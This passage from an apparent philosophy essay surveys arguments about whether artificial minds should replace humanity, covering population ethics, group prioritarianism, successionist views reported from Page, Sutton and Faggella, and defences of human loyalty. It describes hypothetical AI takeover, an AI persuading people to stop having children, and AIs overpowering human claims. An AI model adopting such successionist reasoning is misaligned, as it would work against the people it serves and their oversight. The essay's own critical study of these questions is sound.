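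The strict form of the person-affecting view, on which nothing is worse unless it is worse for someone, cannot explain what the second woman did wrong. It has the same difficulty with climate change. If we carry on with business as usual, the people who suffer for it in later centuries would not have existed had we chosen differently, so we will not have made them worse off. Narveson is willing to accept something like this, arguing in a comment on Singer's text that we can have no agreements with people who do not exist, so how we treat the future depends on the preferences of people alive now. Shiller calls the view that we owe future generations little "extreme" and notes that few people hold it.

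The strict view removes the duty to replace humanity, but it also does not imply that a future without humans would be worse. Suppose a future that contains only humans were exactly as good as one in which an artificial being, Siri, exists in place of one of them. Making Siri happier would then make the second future better than the first. But nobody in the second future would be better off than in the first, since Siri does not exist in the first. On the strict view, the two futures therefore cannot be compared, and the only objection to replacement it allows is that replacement would be worse for people who exist anyway.

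A weaker form treats effects on particular people as one consideration among several. It can imply that business as usual is wrong, because that would lower total well-being in later centuries. But total well-being would also be higher if artificial beings took our place, so the weaker form no longer rules out replacement.

McMahan distinguishes Parfit's cases, in which each of two women has one child whatever she does, from killing an animal and breeding another, which involves creating someone instead of no one. He doubts that reasons carry over from the first kind of choice to the second. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 adds 60 years of life, and so does creating a new person who will live to 60, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do both. This is a good objection to Singer's use of Parfit's cases. It is a weaker objection to Shiller's proposal,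 because a couple who have one artificial child instead of one human child are in much the same position as the woman who could have waited. The objection is strong again if ten artificial children replace one human child, and much of the gain from using resources efficiently might come from those extra children.

### What the last generation would lose

The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given a reason to think we would lose a lot. Danaher describes Scheffler's two thought experiments in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In one, you will live a long and normal life, but a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. In the other, everyone alive is infertile, so humanity will die out, but nobody will die early. Scheffler expects that people would despair in both cases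 and that many of their projects would lose their point. For example, there is less reason to spend your life looking for a cure for cancer if nobody will need it. The infertility case suggests that this despair would not just be grief for their families, because nobody they know would die any sooner.

Danaher accepts this but thinks that artificial successors could keep our lives meaningful just as well. On his reading, this depends on whether those who come after us share our values and carry on projects such as science and art, not on whether they share our genes. Artificial successors might even do this more reliably than humans if they were less prone to disease. He admits that his argument will not persuade readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions. He also allows that humans could have both biological and artificial offspring, so his argument does not require humanity to die out.

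Danaher's reply helps Shiller only if the successors are a lot like us, and some very efficient minds would not be. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants above all for someone to press a red button. Such a mind would have no interest in finishing our work. The last generation would presumably lose less if its successors were more human-like, but those successors might be less efficient, which would weaken the case for creating them.

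Danaher's approach to consciousness carries a further risk because he would infer it from behaviour, as we do with other humans. If that inference were wrong, the last humans might die content, having left the world to machines that felt nothing. They would never have shared Scheffler's worry, but the machines would have no well-being to justify what the humans gave up.

### Whether it matters how humanity ends

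If the last generation really would lose little, there may be nothing wrong with extinction on what Torres calls equivalence views. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and on these views extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, for instance because people suffer or die early. Torres, who holds a qualified view of this kind, imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, using good arguments and no coercion. On equivalence views, nothing is wrong with this unless it makes the last people miserable, which it might do if they despair at knowing that humanity is about to end.

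Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. Shiller's proposal would pass this test if he is right about how it would affect them.

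Other philosophers think that the absence of humans would be a further loss. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children. However, if Shiller's assumptions are correct, most of these losses would not occur. Artificial beings would produce more happiness than future humans would, and they could also make art, do science and act for moral reasons. Some of these philosophers define "human" so broadly that replacement would not count as human extinction. Torres quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Two people could therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction and still disagree completely about Shiller's proposal.

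A third group, whom Torres calls pro-extinctionists, believe it would be better if humans no longer existed. Most of them oppose killing anyone to achieve this. Not all of them would support Shiller's proposal, because some object to creating anyone at all. David Benatar, for example, thinks coming into existence is always a harm, which would presumably be a reason against creating artificial successors too.

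*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) replies that Torres reviewed too few works to claim a consensus about why extinction would be bad, and relied too heavily on imagined scenarios. Vilaça also objects to Torres's use of the label "digital eugenics" for an article Vilaça had co-written, which considered artificial successors only if humanity was already facing extinction. These are reasonable complaints about how Torres describes other people's positions, but they do not affect the distinction between the process and its result. Vilaça grants that Torres's overview may be useful as an introduction.

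### A share for humanity as a group

In 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong tried to show that even people who care only about well-being can oppose replacing humanity. He first explained why this is difficult, using a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement. According to this principle, replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being, makes the world better.

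Suppose 100 humans have 1 unit of well-being each, and this swap is made once. Total well-being rises from 100 to 1,099, and the average rises from 1 to about 10. Prioritarians who add up the square roots of each individual's well-being also get a higher sum, 199 instead of 100. That sum would rise even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, because ten good lives would replace one. All three views therefore favour the swap, and they favour repeating it until no humans are left.

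Hong's alternative is group prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It adds up the well-being within each group, then applies a function, such as the square root, that makes further gains count for less. If AI is 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, and humans get x% of all resources, the value of the outcome using square roots is √x + √(1,000 × (100 − x)). This is highest when the AI share is 1,000 times the human share, which gives humans about 0.1% of resources.

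With logarithms, the value is log x + log(1,000 × (100 − x)), which equals log x + log 1,000 + log(100 − x). AI's efficiency now adds the same amount to the value of every division, so it doesn't affect which division is best, and humans get 50%. If AI were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would still get 50% with logarithms. With square roots they would get only 0.01%, which happens to match the split Shulman and Bostrom propose. Hong chose the square root because it is simple, and his theory does not determine which function is correct.

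Only each group's total matters in this theory, so humans do not lose out merely because there are more digital minds. That is an advantage over ordinary prioritarianism, but it makes the result depend heavily on how we draw the groups. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it can become total utilitarianism. If ten equally efficient kinds of AI each count as a group, the human share under the logarithmic version falls from 50% to about 9%.

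Hong suggests that a grouping matters morally if it helps to explain large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He thinks we should test proposed groupings against our judgments about which distributions are better, though he does not offer a complete theory of groups. That test seems a sensible way to rule out silly groups, such as everyone whose surname starts with K. But it will not persuade someone who doubts that humans should have a separate share, because it relies on the judgment they dispute.

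Hong also holds that we cannot compare outcomes that contain different groups, so we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries. An unwelcome implication is that it would not make the world worse to create a new group by oppressing some existing people, for example by treating bald people slightly worse than everyone else.

Group prioritarianism values humans having a share of resources, but it doesn't give anyone a right to that share. If humans owned everything and digital minds already existed, the square-root version would favour moving 99.9% of resources to the digital minds, whether or not the owners agreed. It also makes no difference under the theory which humans enjoy the human share. Killing one person and creating another who is equally happy would leave the group's total unchanged, so individual humans would be as replaceable as Stephen's pigs. Hong allows that there may be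 reasons against replacing humanity that are unrelated to well-being, and a right not to be killed would have to be one of them.

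## Page's charge of speciesism and the defence of preferring humans

Shiller's plan needs people's agreement, and many would refuse simply because they care about humanity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thought that favouring humans in this way was a prejudice and called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for it. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" around 1970 to mean giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species, and Singer popularised the term in arguing for better treatment of animals. If Page was right, human partiality, which is giving humans more weight because they are one's own kind, is no better a reason to resist replacement than partiality to one's own skin colour would be.

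### What Page reportedly said

None of the accounts comes from Page. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Elon Musk argue, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and objected to treating minds as inferior because they are made of silicon. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, where Musk warned that machines might replace humans entirely. Business Insider (2023), citing the New York Times, dates the argument to Musk's birthday in 2015 and adds that Page expected humans to merge with machines.

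The harshest version of the story comes from Musk's own testimony in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because of the insult. Musk had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission he had helped to give it.

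Page accepts human extinction only in Musk's testimony. In Tegmark's account, Page says that silicon minds deserve equal respect. Someone can agree with that and still hold, as Nozick's side constraints imply, that those minds may not kill anyone.

### Arguments for succession

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity. In November 2026, Axios reported a dispute over whether superintelligent AI should ever make society's decisions. Successionism goes further than the view that it should, since people could hand over those decisions without dying out.

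Some successionists think of AI as our offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. The AI researcher Richard Sutton makes a similar comparison in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But leaving everything to your children doesn't give them permission to kill you or to take your neighbours' house.

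Sutton has argued that succession is inevitable, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber sees humans as a stepping stone towards greater complexity in the universe. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that Guillaume Verdon helped found in 2022, advocates developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon says it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if these predictions are right, they don't show that succession would be good or that anyone should hasten it.

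Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, would hand the world only to a "worthy successor". The journalist Sigal Samuel attended his invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that might not be the best one to carry it. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them.

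Samuel thinks successionism is no longer a fringe view, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium. But guests at a symposium on replacing humanity are a poor sample of the AI industry, and Faggella himself said it was probably the only room in the country where most people held such views. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten mentions that 5–10% of people in AI development hold them, but that figure is hearsay.

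Musk's own position has become harder to describe. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* suggests that he may accidentally have found the meaning of life. By October 2026 he was saying that serving as a boot loader could count as success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). This could mean that he accepts that machines will replace us, or only that he wants superintelligence to spread beyond Earth while humans carry on. He still warns about the risks of AI. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Isaacson that month, Musk predicts that superintelligent AI will treat humans as people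 treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He hopes that a curious AI would find human civilisation worth keeping, but humans would then survive only while they stayed interesting.

### Whether AI descendants would be stranger than human ones

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI descendants forget how different their biological descendants will be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, a 2024 essay, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

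1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary bias towards one's own group.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fill roles humans now fill, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. He also expects future humans to resemble us less than we imagine. Human values have changed enormously, and he thinks the main causes were competition, chance and new technology, not careful reasoning. If this continues, people ten generations from now may have values we would find alien, even if nobody builds advanced AI.

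Carlsmith thinks the part about AI is under-argued. Training an AI to be economically useful doesn't show that it will share human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the power. One reader of the essay replies on Hanson's behalf that AIs would not necessarily unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. That would make a violent takeover less likely, but rival AIs could still outcompete humans and leave them with very little.

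Carlsmith accepts Hanson's facts about human descendants for the sake of argument, but concludes that if future humans would create a world we would find worthless even after full reflection, we have a reason to worry about them too. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost any being is glad to have the values it has, even one that wanted as much suffering as possible. He thinks it is better to ask what the Greeks would say. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, then by his own standards he would have been wrong to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning drives most changes in values.

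Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling our descendants' values, and thinks people who work on AI should too. He distinguishes changing an existing mind from influencing which mind comes to exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith concedes that brainwashing is a more serious worry with current AI training, because it doesn't create a mind from scratch.

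Hanson's comparison also doesn't justify an AI killing people now alive, even if our great-grandchildren will be as strange as any AI. Human values can change while each generation lives out its life and the next one grows up.

### Good successors and worthless ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the best-known opponents of building superintelligent AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such an AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. They don't object to silicon minds as such, though. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares says he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could hardly understand. But he expects a carelessly built AI to create a bleak future with no fun in it for anyone.

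Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) explains how a future could lose nearly all its value through one omission. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky thinks human values have many such parts, and that an AI is unlikely to acquire them all unless its makers know how to put them there.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Faggella mainly about facts, namely what AI development is likely to produce and how well anyone could check the result. If everyone knew that the first superintelligent AI would be conscious, kind and curious, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main objection to the future it would build. Faggella would not call that AI worthy if everyone knew it would feel nothing and make paperclips. Agreement on the facts would not settle whether it is permissible for a successor that really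 is better to replace people who want to stay.

### Loyalty to humans

Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that favouring humans does not require a belief that they matter more to the universe, though critics of speciesism often suppose it does. The universe has no point of view, he argued, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They matter to one another, and he held that their loyalty needs no further support. Samuel makes a similar point against the successionists when she writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we’re valuable to us".

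Williams tested this with a story about aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study our history and conclude that humans will never give up their prejudices, and that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought that even if an impartial judge would agree with the aliens, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", and humans would have no duty to help with their own removal.

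Singer answered that people have often asked this question in wars and racial conflicts, where it makes any doubt look like treason. Williams thought preferring humans differed from racism, because racists seldom say only that someone is white or black. They usually make up false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who save a human before an animal often say simply that she is human. But this is not a strong defence, because a racist who gave up the false claims and openly favoured his own race would still be a racist.

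Loyalty to humanity is better judged by what it is used to justify. Suppose outsiders want a small nation to disappear because its land could support happier people. We would not call its members racist for refusing, even if they refused out of love for their nation. If they used the same love to justify enslaving their neighbours, the charge would be fair. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to be replaced, including by the voluntary extinction that Shiller recommends, without justifying the mistreatment of digital minds. This answers much of the comparison with racial supremacy that Shulman and Bostrom raise, though not where humans use loyalty to claim nearly all the resources.

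Williams assumes that the aliens are good. Alexander doubts this in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), arguing that aliens who wanted to kill everyone on Earth and take the planet would not be as superior as they thought. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends a violent AI takeover by citing the AI's excellent character. It is weaker if the AI, like the one Torres imagines, only persuades people to stop having children.

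### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for keeping things as they are. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that we have a reason to keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something slightly better. He had used the same pencil eraser since 1963 and didn't want a new one, although a new one would have worked better. The eraser mattered to Cohen personally, but he thought that people in general have a reason to preserve a fine building or an old institution. In his view, someone who would always swap a valuable thing for a better one cares about the amount of value in the world rather than the thing itself.

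*Alignment and succession*, an essay on successionism, makes a similar point by imagining an engineered forest with trees that are easy to climb, glowing mushrooms, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone. A person could be delighted to see such a forest planted without wanting it to replace the forests that already exist.

Cohen's reason for preserving existing things of value applies to humanity even if nobody has a right to its continued existence. Shiller would keep a token number of humans to preserve the species, but doing so would not preserve most of our languages, cities and traditions. Cohen didn't think, however, that we should keep existing things whatever the alternative. If we counted existing value double, a replacement would have to be more than twice as good. That would protect humanity from a successor that was 50% better but not from one that was 1,000 times better.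 Once digital minds had built a civilisation of their own, there would be the same reason to preserve it.

### Weighing well-being by connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to build loyalty into the way we add up well-being. Utilitarians give everyone's well-being a weight of 1. Egoists give their own well-being a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0. Eigenism multiplies each being's well-being by its connectedness to the person or community making the choice, and then adds up the results:

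S = Σ c × w

Here w is a being's well-being and c is its connectedness to you, a number from 0 to 1. Connectedness depends on how much of your memories, values and history the being also carries, and the weight of each piece of information is divided among the beings that carry it. A memory you share only with your sister therefore connects you to her much more than a language you share with a billion people does.

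In Hendrycks's example, a utilitarian mayor of Chicago might sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. Hendrycks thinks this would betray the city, because the mayor's job is to look after an existing community and the monster has no connection to it. He also argues that nearly identical strangers must divide the credit for connectedness, which prevents replacement because even a trillion of them would share only a small, fixed amount.

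The argument works against large numbers of barely happy AIs, but not against super-beneficiaries. Suppose each human has a well-being of 1, and a tenth of what makes up the human community is generic, such as common languages and widely known facts. A vast number of AIs learn this generic tenth from human writing and take nearly all the credit for it. The humans keep the other nine-tenths for as long as they exist.

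| Who exists (illustrative figures) | Eigenist score for the human community |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 |
| Humans and countless AIs with a well-being of 0.01 each | 0.901 |
| Humans and countless AIs with a well-being of 1,000 each | 100.9 |
| Only the AIs with a well-being of 1,000 each | 100 |

The barely happy AIs lower the score, as Hendrycks says, but his proof assumes that the newcomers are less happy than the people already there. If the newcomers are much happier, the score rises, and it stays at about 100 times its starting value even after all the humans are gone. Eigenism prefers keeping the humans alongside the AIs, but only by a small margin. If taking the humans' resources made each AI just 1% better off, the score without humans would be 101, and Eigenism would favour replacement.

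Hendrycks also offers a version that gives extra weight to people nobody could replace. It takes the logarithm of an irreplaceable person's well-being, which falls towards minus infinity as well-being approaches zero. If death counts as zero well-being, no benefit to others could justify killing such a person, and Hendrycks compares this to an absolute right. But to deal with suffering, he changes the formula to the logarithm of (well-being + 1). This is zero at death instead of minus infinity, so a large enough benefit to others could outweigh a life.

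### Boundaries between different kinds of mind

Carlsmith looks for protection in how agents treat each other, whatever their values. *Being nicer than Clippy*, another of his 2024 essays, is named after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. He argues that killing people for their atoms would be wrong even if the AI wanted the atoms for something much better than paperclips, such as hedonium. People who disagree deeply about religion or art can live together because they don't take each other's homes or control each other's bodies. Carlsmith thinks that humans and AIs with different values should, where possible, respect similar boundaries.

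Like Nozick's view of rights, this answers the charge of speciesism, because the same rules protect humans and AIs. An AI may not cut off a town's electricity to run more copies of itself, and humans may not delete a conscious AI just because its values seem strange to them. Humans may still defend themselves, and Carlsmith points out that tolerance has never required people to trust a neighbour who wants to kill their children, and that fearing such a neighbour isn't prejudice.

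Like side constraints, boundaries don't settle who may claim an empty galaxy or how many new minds anyone may create. They also protect people only when enforced. If AIs held most of the power, as Carlsmith fears, humans would still have a claim to their homes and lives but might be unable to make the AIs respect it.
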